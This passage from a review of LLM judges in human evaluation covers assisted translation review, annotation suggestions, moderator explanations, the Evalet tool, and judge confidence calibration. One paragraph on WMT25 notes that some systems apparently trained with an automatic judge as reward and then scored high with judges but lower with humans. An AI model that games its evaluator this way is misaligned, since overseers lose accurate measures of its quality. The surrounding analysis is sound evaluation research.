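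The ranking gives some reason for concern because both the judge and the assisted reviewers put a translation system based on GPT-4 first, and the judge was also GPT-4. The human translation ranked first in the expert annotations that Kocmi and colleagues used as their standard. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward systems built on the judge's model and suggest generating the marks with two different LLMs. They also advise against using assisted reviews to evaluate automatic judges, since the reviews would favor the judge that supplied the marks.

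### Skipping segments that the judge finds clean

GPT-4 marked no errors in 23.8% of the segments. Reviewers added no marks to about 88% of these either, and such segments received an average score of 95. The researchers calculated the effect of skipping review for every segment GPT-4 left unmarked and automatically giving it a score of 100. The better set of translations stayed the same in 77 of the 78 possible pairings of the 13 sets. A campaign could therefore save up to 24% of its budget, compared with the 10% that the marks saved on each segment.

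Skipping review of segments the judge finds clean is safer for comparing systems than for catching individual errors. Of the study's 2,691 segments, the judge found about 640 clean, and reviewers marked at least one error in roughly 77 of those. A few errors spread over 13 sets hardly change an average, but if a company published every translation its judge found clean, readers would see all 77 flawed segments. Similarly, the online shop's customer would receive the wrong refund deadline if the judge overlooked it and the shop sent the answer without review. Auditing a sample of unflagged answers would at least show how often this happens.

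The true number of errors in the skipped segments is probably higher than 77, because the reviewers who checked them could see that the judge had marked nothing, and some may have read less carefully as a result. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), two automatic detectors, one of them based on GPT-4o, covered only 36% to 49% of the errors that human reviewers working independently had marked with ESA. A missing highlight is therefore weak evidence that a passage is correct. These figures don't show how many unmarked segments contain errors, since a detector can miss one error in a segment and mark another.

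Human reviewers miss errors too. In the same comparison, ESA reviewers covered only 52% of the errors marked by highly skilled professional translators who used a different procedure. A team that uses one ordinary human review to estimate how many errors its judge misses will therefore tend to underestimate the number.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) names accurate error detection and the balance between precision and recall as persistent challenges for automatic systems. For its 2026 conference, WMT added a separate competition for systems that identify error-free segments (WMT, 2026). A team has to make the same decision about a segment before skipping its review.

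### Later campaigns

WMT's 2025 campaign used LLM judges mainly to help choose which translation systems people would review. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers based this choice on the scores of two LLM judges combined with other automatic measures. For most languages, the reviewers then marked errors themselves with ESA. The organizers dropped the planted errors of earlier years because they were costly and unreliable. Instead, they had two people review each segment and gave everyone working on a language one task in common, so that they could compare reviewers.

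The results suggest a reason not to show reviewers a judge's marks in such a competition. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human reviewers rated it considerably lower than the best systems. The organizers also note that some participants had used one of the automatic judging methods as a reward in training. If a system has been trained to score well with a judge, that judge may not mark the system's remaining errors, and reviewers who rely on the highlights will be more likely to miss them.

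For 2026, WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA, in which reviewers see several translations of the same text side by side. In the method's main trial, on English-to-Japanese translations, reviewers took 77.8 seconds per segment when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 when they saw three. This is a much larger reduction than the 10% from GPT-4's marks, and it requires no judge, though the languages and reviewers were different. Reviewers also agreed more closely. However, they marked 1.5 errors per segment instead of 1.9, so they may have been faster partly because they searched less thoroughly.

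Teams can try the assisted version in Pearmut, the review tool that WMT uses in 2026. One of its standard procedures includes marks supplied by an automatic system (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026).

### Suggested labels in AnnoABSA

A small trial outside translation found a larger saving per item. *AnnoABSA* (2026), by Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, describes a tool for labeling opinions in texts such as restaurant reviews. For each opinion, the annotator records what it is about, its category, the words that express it, and whether it is positive, negative or neutral. In "The pizza was delicious", the annotator would select "pizza" and "delicious", choose a food category and label the opinion positive. An LLM can fill in these entries first for the annotator to correct.

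Eight annotators experienced in this kind of labeling labeled 50 examples with suggestions and 50 without, on separate days. The researchers varied the order of the sessions and which examples came with suggestions. On average, annotators took 34.8 seconds per example without suggestions and 24.2 seconds with them, a statistically significant reduction of 30%. Because each person worked under both conditions, differences between people can't explain the result as they might in the ESA study.

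The saving may have been larger because an annotator working without suggestions has to select two passages and choose two labels for every opinion, so a correct suggestion removes several steps. An ESA reviewer only has to highlight a passage and set its severity, and most of the work is reading. However, Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions did not save their crowdworkers time.

The AnnoABSA trial did not measure whether the labels were correct, so it can't show whether annotators were faster because the suggestions were good or because they accepted wrong ones without checking. Mistakes could also spread. For each suggestion, the tool gives the LLM the ten most similar finished examples, so a wrong label that an annotator accepts may later be used as an example for similar sentences.

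## General and specific explanations for content moderators at Snapchat

Social media companies use automatic systems to remove the clearest violations of their rules, while human moderators judge less certain cases and posts that users have reported. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations helped 25 experienced Snapchat moderators decide faster. They compared general explanations, which state the rule a post may have broken, with specific ones, which mark the offending words.

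### Three displays of a post

The posts came from PLEAD, a collection of 3,535 English posts that Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) describe in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*. They divided a hate speech policy into rules and each rule into elements. A post breaks a rule only if it contains every element. For example, a post breaks the rule on derogation if it expresses an insulting opinion about a target because of a protected characteristic, such as nationality or sex. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a degrading comparison, but professions aren't protected, so it isn't hate speech under this policy. Crowdworkers marked the words that supplied each element. They also marked any words that showed the author was quoting an insult to reject it, which makes a post acceptable.

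In one example post, the author complains about a trip to Poland and adds that "Polish people are so nasty". The three displays would present this post as follows.

| Display | What the moderator sees |
|---|---|
| Post alone | The post |
| Post with the policy rule | The post, and a paragraph defining hate speech as content that demeans people for their race, national origin, religion or another listed trait |
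| Post with tagged passages | The post, with "Polish people" marked as the target, "Polish" as the protected characteristic and "are so nasty" as a derogatory opinion |

The rule shows the moderator only which criterion is at issue, while the tags show the marked passages and the kind of fault. Neither display included a written rationale or a confidence figure.

Each moderator judged 2,400 different posts, 800 in each of the three displays. The researchers varied the order of the displays and rotated three sets of posts among them, so that no display always had the easier posts. They asked moderators to judge the post, not the explanation, and told them the platform was recording their times.

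In each display, 80% of the posts were violations with a correct explanation, 10% were violations with a wrong explanation, and 10% were acceptable posts explained as violations. The researchers made the wrong tags by altering the human ones, for example by marking the wrong phrase as the target or removing the mark on words that rejected an insult. They then edited the results by hand because they feared that obvious errors would lead moderators to ignore all the explanations.

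### How much time the explanations saved

Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. After adjusting for post length and each moderator's usual speed, Calabrese and colleagues found that showing the policy rule changed the average time by 0.02 seconds, which was not significant. Tagged passages saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. With them, a moderator who needs four hours for 800 posts would finish about 18 minutes earlier.

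Both estimates have a standard error of 0.32 seconds, so the tags probably save between 0.7 and 2 seconds. The rule could still have a small effect, saving or adding up to about 0.6 seconds.

Experienced moderators already know the policy, which is probably why showing them the rule didn't help. A moderator who had just learned the policy might benefit more. In the shop example, a general explanation would be "Answers must agree with company policy", while a specific one would mark "within 60 days". A moderator who knows the rules can often decide from the post itself, but the shop's reviewer also needs the returns policy to see that the deadline is wrong. So tags alone would probably help less with factual errors than with insults.

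The moderators differed widely in speed. With posts alone, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. The effect of the explanations on speed also varied among moderators.

| Change in speed compared with posts alone | Policy rule | Tagged passages |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly faster | 5 moderators | 9 moderators |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Significantly slower | 7 | 3 |

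All three moderators who were slower with tags had seen the tags first. Of the nine who started with tags, two were faster with them, compared with seven of the 16 who saw them later. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that moderators needed time to get used to the posts, whatever the display. Nearly half said afterwards that the posts differed from those they usually moderate, for example in slang and topics.

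Practice can't explain the average saving, since each display came first about equally often. But it makes individual results hard to interpret, because a moderator who started with posts alone might have been faster with tags only because of practice. The table therefore doesn't show that tags help some people and slow others down.

### Accuracy when the explanation was wrong

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, which ranged from 73% to 92% when they saw only the posts. The researchers also found no significant change when they looked separately at the acceptable posts and at the violations with wrong explanations.

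These results are only weak evidence that moderators resisted wrong explanations. When a violation had the wrong words tagged, a moderator who believed the tags would still give the correct verdict. Only the 80 acceptable posts in each display could show whether moderators relied too much on the explanations. Those posts hardly affect overall accuracy, because someone who called every post a violation would be right 90% of the time.

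The labels treated as correct answers are also open to question, because they came mostly from crowdworkers, while platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as the standard. Snapchat's rules were broader than the policy behind PLEAD, so the researchers had to relabel some posts that threatened or insulted people outside protected groups.

### What moderators preferred

In a survey after the experiment, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags, 8% preferred the rule and 8% had no preference. They also reported using the two kinds of explanation differently.

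| Reported use | Policy rule | Tagged passages |
|---|---|---|
| Used consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Consulted only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored | 12% | 8% |

A tool could therefore show the tags immediately and the rule only when a moderator clicks a button. Moderators complained that some tags were wrong. They also complained that they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context, which may explain why the saving was small. Assisted translation reviewers also seem to have kept reading the whole text.

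Moderators said that slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context made them unsure in their regular work. Tags don't explain what a word means. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that might help. It looks up words in lists of derogatory terms and their meanings, compiled from Wiktionary, and an LLM then selects the meaning that fits the post. One Greek word, for example, can mean "sister" or "nun" but is also used as a slur. People rated the system's explanations highly, but those ratings don't show whether the explanations would help moderators decide faster or more accurately.

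### Tags from people and tags from models

The Snapchat experiment tested explanations that people had written or checked, not the output of an LLM judge. Calabrese and colleagues chose this approach because the best model then available reached an F1 score of only 53% on PLEAD. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one figure:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Calabrese, Ross and Lapata computed this score on parts of the explanation. The Polish example has four parts: the rule with its list of three elements, and the words marked for each element. If a model marks "so nasty" instead of "are so nasty", three of the four parts match. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 75%, although a moderator would hardly notice the difference.

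The model's complete explanation matched the human one for only 13.9% of posts, so an F1 of 53% doesn't mean that 53% of the explanations were right. Some of the explanations that didn't match may still have been good enough to use. People also disagreed about the exact words. On posts that weren't hateful, one crowdworker's tags scored 61.5% when compared with the other crowdworkers' tags, while the model scored 36.2%.

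Wrong tags can cancel out the time that correct tags save. For example, if correct tags in the Snapchat experiment saved 2 seconds and wrong ones added 1.3, the average saving with 80% of the tags correct would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.34 seconds, as observed. With half of them correct, it would be only 0.35 seconds. The researchers did not publish separate times for correct and wrong tags, so the accuracy below which tags would slow moderators down is unknown.

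The 2022 model was much smaller than current LLMs, which can produce both kinds of explanation on request. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) first has a model decide on a post, then asks it which element of the post triggered the decision and which exact words of the policy support it. Software can check whether the quoted words appear in the policy, but not whether the model applied them correctly.

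### Later experiments with model-written explanations

The main aims of giving moderators explanations are faster, more accurate and more consistent decisions, according to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). In *Hate Explained* (2025), Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues report an experiment that suggests these aims can conflict. They had GPT-4o tag posts and trained a smaller model on its tags. They showed the smaller model's tags to 100 crowdworkers, who judged about 63 posts each. "Intent" tags marked words that expressed, for example, a threat or an insult. For comparison, they showed some posts with random tags.

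| Display | Accuracy | Time per post |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | 67% | 27.0 seconds |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 seconds |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 seconds |

Intent tags made the crowdworkers more accurate but slower, whereas Snapchat's moderators became faster with no significant change in accuracy. The crowdworkers probably had more to learn from the tags because they knew less about hate speech policy. They also had to rate how helpful the tags were, which may account for some of the extra time. Random tags hardly reduced accuracy but added 11 seconds per post. But random tags are often easy to recognize as wrong, so this result doesn't show how people would respond to a plausible mistake. The test may also have favored the intent tags, because senior moderators selected the posts and kept only those on which at least four of the five agreed.

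Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, compared specific explanations with a bare verdict. They asked 232 crowdworkers whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation based on the labels of one demographic group, and the correct answer was the majority label from a wider group of annotators. In one condition, participants also saw signals, which are short descriptions of features that an LLM had found in the conversation. The researchers had trained the LLM to choose signals that add something to the recommendation. They define the value of the signals as

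(best possible accuracy with recommendation and signals) − (best possible accuracy with recommendation alone)

Participants were right 60.9% of the time with these signals and 49.8% without them. A separate model's direct prediction didn't help (48.2%), although in theory it contained at least as much useful information. Signals from a method that ignored the recommendation didn't help either (48.0%). To be useful, a specific explanation therefore also has to tell people something they wouldn't otherwise take into account. The published results don't include decision times.

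The clearest evidence about plausible but wrong explanations comes from an older model, GPT-3. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues had it write two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one arguing that the tweet was hateful and one arguing that it was not. They recruited 2,400 crowdworkers to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with different people seeing different explanations. Tweets that the original annotators had labeled as not hateful averaged 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 with an argument that they were hateful, and 2.73 with the opposite argument. For tweets labeled as hateful, an argument that they were not hateful lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem outside moderation, where explanations increased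 reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets, but this figure probably overstates the effect. It counts tweets whose majority label differed between people who saw an explanation and an earlier group who didn't. The two groups were different people, with only three raters per tweet in each, and the original annotators had disagreed about half of the tweets. Some labels would therefore have changed without any explanation, and a second group without explanations would have shown how many.

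Showing both arguments together barely changed the average ratings, but many individual labels still changed when the arguments were short. Longer, step-by-step arguments led to fewer misclassifications, but a pair averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 people didn't scroll down to read everything. For a moderator who spends 18 seconds on a post, reading that much would take far more time than the tags saved.

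Good advice can also have uneven effects. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between consumers and merchants. Half the study tested people without advice, and the other half gave them suggestions that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgments but presented as AI output. People without advice showed five biases in favor of the merchant. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another. Because the suggestions were good, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an LLM judge favored merchants.

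## Evalet: judging fragments of an output instead of the whole

Snapchat's moderators worked slightly faster when the marked words in a post were labeled with their role, but people had written or checked those labels. In Evalet, an LLM judge writes the labels. The tool then groups similar passages from many outputs so that a reviewer can look for patterns instead of reading flags one by one. Kim and colleagues built it for developers who want to find recurring faults in a model's outputs and check whether the judge's assessments make sense.

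### How Evalet divides up an output

The user uploads the outputs and describes each criterion in ordinary language. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then takes six steps for each criterion, all in response to a single prompt.

1. It reads the whole output and notes its impressions. Without this step, the judge often overlooked parts of the output.
2. It copies out every fragment, good or bad, that bears on the criterion.
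3. It analyzes how each fragment affects the criterion.
4. It gives each fragment a short label for its function, meaning what the fragment does in the text that matters for the criterion.
5. It rates each function as positive (meets the criterion) or negative (fails it).
6. It summarizes these assessments in an overall rationale.

The reviewer sees positive fragments in green and negative ones in orange, and can click on a fragment to read its label and the judge's reason. For each negative fragment, Evalet shows a quality dimension, a marked passage, a concern and a short rationale. It doesn't give a confidence score or outside evidence.

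In one example, a model explains T cells, a type of immune cell, to a young child by saying that they are "shooting their special microscopic guns". For engagement, Evalet labels the function of this phrase as personification, which helps hold the child's attention. For age appropriateness, it labels the function as war-related imagery, which counts against the explanation. A developer who saw only a high score for engagement and a middling one for age appropriateness wouldn't know that the same phrase had affected both. With the two labels, the developer can tell the model to keep the personification but remove the war imagery.

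### Patterns across outputs

Another fragment describes something that can "move like giant armored tanks". It shares no words with the fragment about guns, but it also evokes war. Evalet converts the function labels into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, plots similar labels close together on a map, and groups them with a clustering algorithm. An LLM then names the groups, and Evalet combines them into broader ones.

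This works only if the labels are general enough to apply to many outputs, like "war-related imagery" rather than "T cells with guns". Kim and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge because most of the models they tried kept writing labels tied to the topic of the output.

A large group of negative functions points to a recurring fault in the model, while a group with mixed ratings may point to an inconsistent judge. In a walkthrough of the tool, the judge approves of the metaphor in the advertising line "Illuminate your next chapter" but faults the one in "Calm is just a drop away!" as unoriginal. A reviewer who read the two advertisements an hour apart would probably not notice the difference in standards.

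Groups can also show that a judge is consistently too generous. Kim and colleagues had Evalet assess 210 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, for signs that the model was reflecting on its own thinking. The judge gave credit when the model asked itself a question, even if the model answered it immediately and the question contributed nothing.

Suppose the shop's chatbot gives the 60-day refund deadline in 40 answers. If the judge's flags appear as one group, the reviewer can look up the policy once and decide on all 40. That could save far more time than reading each flag faster, though the study of Evalet didn't measure this. Deciding on all 40 together could also spread a mistake, because the group might include answers to loyalty members, for whom 60 days is correct.

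A reviewer who disagrees with a rating can save the function as an example of something to rate positively, rate negatively or ignore. Evalet adds these examples to the judge's prompt for the next run.

### What the score hides

Evalet also computes an overall score for each criterion:

score = P / (P + N)

where P is the number of positive functions and N the number of negative ones. Suppose that for age appropriateness the judge extracts four fragments from the T cell explanation, two with simple vocabulary and two with war imagery. The score is 2 / 4 = 50%. Unlike a "3 out of 5", this number has an explanation that the reviewer can check word by word.

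However, every function has the same weight. In the shop's refund answer, the judge might extract three fragments for accuracy: the wrong deadline, the correct packaging rule and the correct payment time. The score would be 67%. An answer with the right deadline and the wrong payment time would also score 67%, although its mistake would make the customer wait a few days rather than lose the refund. If the chatbot added five correct but trivial statements to the original answer, the score would rise to 7 / 8 = 88% with the deadline still wrong. The MQM formula in translation review has neither problem, since it gives major errors more weight and correct text doesn't cancel them out.

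Omissions are also hard to score this way. The refund answer leaves out return postage, so the judge has no words to extract. The prompt lets the judge treat the whole output as one fragment and record an omission there, but a serious omission would still be only one function among many.

Despite these weaknesses, Evalet's score did fairly well on 432 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a collection in which people had chosen the better answer in each pair. It was higher for the better answer in 80.1% of the pairs, compared with 75.5% for a conventional 1-to-5 score by the same model. The researchers counted ties as errors, which puts a five-point scale at a disadvantage because two answers often get the same number. If the conventional score produced about nine more ties per hundred pairs than Evalet's, breaking ties at random would close the gap.

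Some of Evalet's errors came from ignoring how serious a fault was, and others came from ignoring the context. For example, when a user asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the judge marked several harmless sentences as harmful.

### The study with ten practitioners

Kim and colleagues recruited ten people through online forums at their institution. All had worked on projects that used LLMs, eight of them for at least a year. Each person used Evalet for one task and a baseline for another, and the researchers varied the order.

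One task used 100 short horror stories, which the judge had assessed for atmosphere, and the other used 100 advertising posts, which it had assessed for emotional effect. GPT-4o mini had written all the stories and posts. Both versions of the tool used the same assessments. For each output, the baseline showed an overall score, an overall rationale and a one-line summary of that rationale. It also highlighted the fragments the judge had considered and included a map of whole outputs. Any advantage of Evalet therefore comes from giving each fragment its own label, rating and reason, not from highlighting alone.

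Participants had 15 minutes to list problems with the outputs and with the judge's assessments. A problem with an assessment could be a rating they disagreed with or an inconsistency between ratings.

| Average per participant | Evalet | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found with the judge's assessments | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Problems found with the outputs | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in being able to resolve the output problems, out of 7 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
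| Times they opened an output in detail | 21 | 34 |
| Perceived workload | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The study's main claim, that participants found 48% more misjudgments with Evalet, comes from the first row and amounts to 1.1 more per participant. With only ten participants, the uncertainty is large. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published test statistic runs from about 0.1 to 2.1 more. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the study made many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance.

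Participants also listed fewer problems with the outputs when they used Evalet. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it nearly cancels the gain, for a total of 6.1 problems with Evalet and 5.9 with the baseline. Evalet may therefore have directed people's attention toward the judge more than it helped them find problems overall. That is useful for a team auditing its judge, but less clearly useful for a team looking for bad outputs. Participants did feel more able to fix the problems they found with Evalet.

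The count of misjudgments also doesn't show whether participants were right. Horror and emotional effect are matters of taste, so the researchers had no correct ratings to compare with. Objecting to a sensible rating added to the count just as catching a real mistake did. The study therefore can't show whether Evalet reduced over-reliance or under-reliance.

The study also can't show that Evalet saves time, because everyone had the same 15 minutes. Participants opened fewer whole outputs with Evalet than with the baseline, but they spent more effort moving among fragments and groups, and their perceived workload was about the same. One participant found the map of fragments complex and said the baseline's map was less tiring to look at.

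### What people did when they couldn't check the judge

With the baseline, participants had to compare an overall rationale with a whole story or advertisement. Some over-relied on the judge, accepting its view without much checking. One said that he moved on if an output scored 100% and the one-line summary seemed to make sense. Others under-relied on the judge because they distrusted its rationales. They ignored them and read the outputs themselves, so the judge saved them no work.

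Seven of the ten participants said they used the scores to decide which outputs to open, whether or not they trusted the scores, and they often chose outputs that scored 0% or 100%. An output with nine good fragments and one dangerous one scores 90%, so reviewers may never open it. They could also easily skip the T cell explanation because its score is middling. Outputs with extreme scores are a poor sample for estimating how often the judge is wrong, because it may make more mistakes on mixed outputs. Opening some outputs at random would give a better estimate.

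Participants then had ten minutes to correct two known problems with the judge, such as its approval of stories that state a character's fear outright. They could rewrite the criterion or add examples, and the researchers tested the revised criterion on new outputs. For the advertisements, the corrections succeeded in 77.0% of cases with Evalet and 72.7% with the baseline. For the horror stories, they succeeded in 24.9% with Evalet and 37.7% with the baseline. Each figure comes from only five people, so the differences are uncertain, but Kim and colleagues found a likely reason for Evalet's poor result on the horror stories. The baseline let people select the few words they objected to, while Evalet made them save a whole fragment as an example, sometimes several sentences long, and the extra words could mislead the judge about what the example was meant to show.

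Some participants also said that reading fragments made them lose sight of an output's structure and coherence. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with fragments to refine the criteria and correct the judge, then returning to whole outputs. They also suggest having the judge label qualities of the whole text, such as a comedic tone, and adding these to the map.

### Faults that the judge never extracts

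A reviewer can reject a bad rating only if the judge extracted the fragment being rated. To test extraction, Kim and colleagues used Scarecrow, a collection of machine-written passages in which ten people had marked errors. The judge extracted fragments from 90.2% of the sentences that most annotators considered faulty, compared with 84.3% when the same model gave a score first and picked out fragments afterwards.

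The test was easier than normal use. The researchers kept only the 402 passages with at least three errors that most annotators agreed on, so the faults were probably fairly obvious. They also assessed each passage only on the criteria under which people had found errors. And the measure counts a faulty sentence as covered if the judge extracted any part of it, even if the judge didn't rate that part negatively. The share of faults that Evalet would flag could therefore be well below 90%.

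Precision was 60.7%, meaning about four in ten of the sentences the judge picked out were not ones most annotators considered faulty. The prompt asks for good fragments as well as bad ones, so that share isn't a false-alarm rate.

Even with 90% recall, a judge will miss faults in many outputs. If it has a 9.8% chance of missing each faulty sentence, independently of the others, it will miss at least one in about 27% of outputs that contain three. A missed fault has no color or label and doesn't affect the score. If it is the only fault, the output scores 100%, and a reviewer who trusts high scores will move on. In the translation study, most assisted reviewers noticed nonsense that the judge hadn't highlighted, but they were still reading the whole text, which Evalet's users have less reason to do.

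The map can make this worse if the judge systematically misses one kind of fault. A judge that never extracts refund deadlines would produce no group for them, and the shop might conclude that its chatbot had no problem with deadlines. Kim and colleagues propose a second map of the text that the judge did not assess. This would show reviewers what the judge had skipped, but they would still have to find the faults themselves.

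### Other tools for inspecting a judge

*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from IBM Research that looks for patterns without dividing outputs into fragments. A judge writes a critique and a score for each whole output. An LLM then shortens the critiques of imperfect outputs, lists the recurring issues and matches each critique to one or more of them. The user sees how common each issue is and can open the outputs flagged for it.

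Because the critiques cover whole outputs, this method handles omissions more easily than Evalet does. When the researchers applied it to Mixtral 8x7B's answers to technical support questions, the most common issue was missing details or steps, which appeared in 36.3% of the answers. A lack of specificity and completeness appeared in 31.2%. These two issues overlap so much that a developer might struggle to decide what to fix first.

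Twelve practitioners and researchers tried CLEAR and answered a questionnaire. Their ratings averaged 4.25 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness, presumably out of 5. Some found the issues vague or couldn't tell which were most critical, and users asked for severity labels and better highlighting in the critiques. The study had no comparison tool and didn't time anyone, so the rating for saving time reflects only the participants' impressions.

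A judge's explanation can also change a reviewer's verdict. In Ashktorab and colleagues' EvalAssist study, 15 practitioners entered the verdict they expected for an output, then compared it with the judge's verdict and explanation. Some changed their expected verdicts after reading the explanations, which often convinced them. One said the judge had been more accurate than he was and had exposed gaps in his quick assessment. These changes may be improvements, but the participants had written their own criteria and there were no independent correct answers to check the verdicts against.

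In that study, 35% of the evaluations carried a warning that the verdict had changed with the order of the options. Some participants took the warning as a cue to reword their criteria. This is a more modest kind of explanation, since it shows the user that a verdict is unstable but gives no reasons for the verdict.

Another design, presented in *Lexara* (Palani and Setlur, 2026), lets users replace the judge's scores when they disagree. The tool assesses chatbots that answer questions about data with charts and text. It shows the judge's rationales next to the charts, along with differences between the code for the chatbot's chart and a reference version. Six developers used it for two weeks and kept diaries. Palani and Setlur report that the models these developers considered stronger generally had higher average scores. But the developers ranked the models after using the tool, which displayed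 those scores, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement.

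## How a judge's confidence is measured and used to route items

Evalet doesn't show how likely its rating of each fragment is to be right, so users have to find the judge's mistakes themselves. A confidence score for each verdict could help them find likely mistakes and decide which items to escalate, but only if wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores than right ones.

### Five ways to obtain a confidence figure

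The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask for a probability or a rating along with its verdict. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had GPT-5 decide which of two stories was closer in plot to a third and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The model agreed with human annotators 81.0% of the time overall and 92.8% of the time when it rated its confidence 5. They tested only 100 sets of stories, so the 92.8% figure is rough.

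Software can also read the probability that the model gives its chosen label, as EvalAssist does, though some companies restrict access to these probabilities.

Another method is to repeat the judgment and count how often the verdict stays the same. This doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the judge JEV changed none of its decisions across 96 repeated requests, so counting agreement would have given all its verdicts 100% confidence, including the wrong ones. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) varies the prompt instead. It uses five prompts, each with a different set of five examples of how a human annotator chose between two answers. The confidence is the judge's average probability for its verdict across the five prompts, so it falls when the examples lead the judge to different verdicts.

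A team can also compare several judges, but their agreement means little if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined how three low-priced LLM judges had rated the items behind 84 of JEV's most confident errors. In 96.0% of cases, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as JEV. If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Not all of the 84 errors were clear mistakes, since the human raters had disagreed on most of the items that had several raters.

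Finally, a team can train a separate model to predict when the judge is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the judge's internal numerical state. The probes' confidence estimates were better calibrated than those obtained by asking the judge or sampling it repeatedly, and took about a tenth of the computation. However, probes require access to that internal state, which users of a commercial model normally don't have.

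### Setting a threshold with ten items

Suppose the online shop has people check ten of its judge's verdicts, with the following results.

| Confidence | 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 93% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

The shop will accept verdicts at or above some threshold and escalate the others. Two numbers describe the effect of a threshold:

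coverage = accepted verdicts / all verdicts

accuracy on accepted items = correct accepted verdicts / accepted verdicts

| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4 | 40% | 100% |
| 93% | 5 | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 7 | 70% | 86% |
| 65% | 9 | 90% | 78% |
| None | 10 | 100% | 70% |

If the shop wants at least 85% of accepted verdicts to be right and as few escalations as possible, it should set the confidence threshold at 80%. It would then escalate three items, including two of the three wrong verdicts, but accept the third wrong verdict, which has a confidence of 93%.

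Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the confidence figures are from the actual accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort verdicts into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Splitting the shop's ten verdicts at 90% confidence gives two groups of five. The top group has an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 16 points. The bottom group has an average confidence of 72% and an accuracy of 60%, a gap of 12 points. Each group holds half the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 12 = 14 points.

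AUROC measures how well the confidence scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. The shop has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one wrong and one right verdict. The wrong verdict has lower confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17 / 21 = 0.81.

A judge can score perfectly on ECE and still fail on AUROC. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports the same confidence for everything. If the shop's judge reported 70% for all ten verdicts, its ECE would be zero, because seven of the ten are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold could separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones. The judge would also stop being calibrated once customers started asking harder questions.

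### Does stated confidence match accuracy and behavior?

In 2024, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo was badly overconfident when it judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The ECE was about 0.22 for both its label probabilities and its stated confidence. The AUROC was 0.64 for the label probabilities and only 0.55 for the stated confidence. Varying the examples in the prompt cut the ECE to 0.095 and raised the AUROC to 0.72. Examples with random labels gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.71, so most of the improvement did not come from the annotators' preferences shown in the examples.

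*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 later models on difficult comparisons and again found overconfidence. But the usual advice to prefer label probabilities may be out of date. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that stated confidence is now the better signal for leading proprietary models. Warning these models about overconfidence and having them debate their own verdict improved calibration further, with little loss of accuracy. Older models lost more accuracy with the same additions.

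Current models still differ widely in how often they are highly confident when wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to state its probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91 on three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, GPT-6 Astra made 25% of its errors with at least 90% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 68% of its errors at that level, so a 90% threshold would let through about two-thirds of them.

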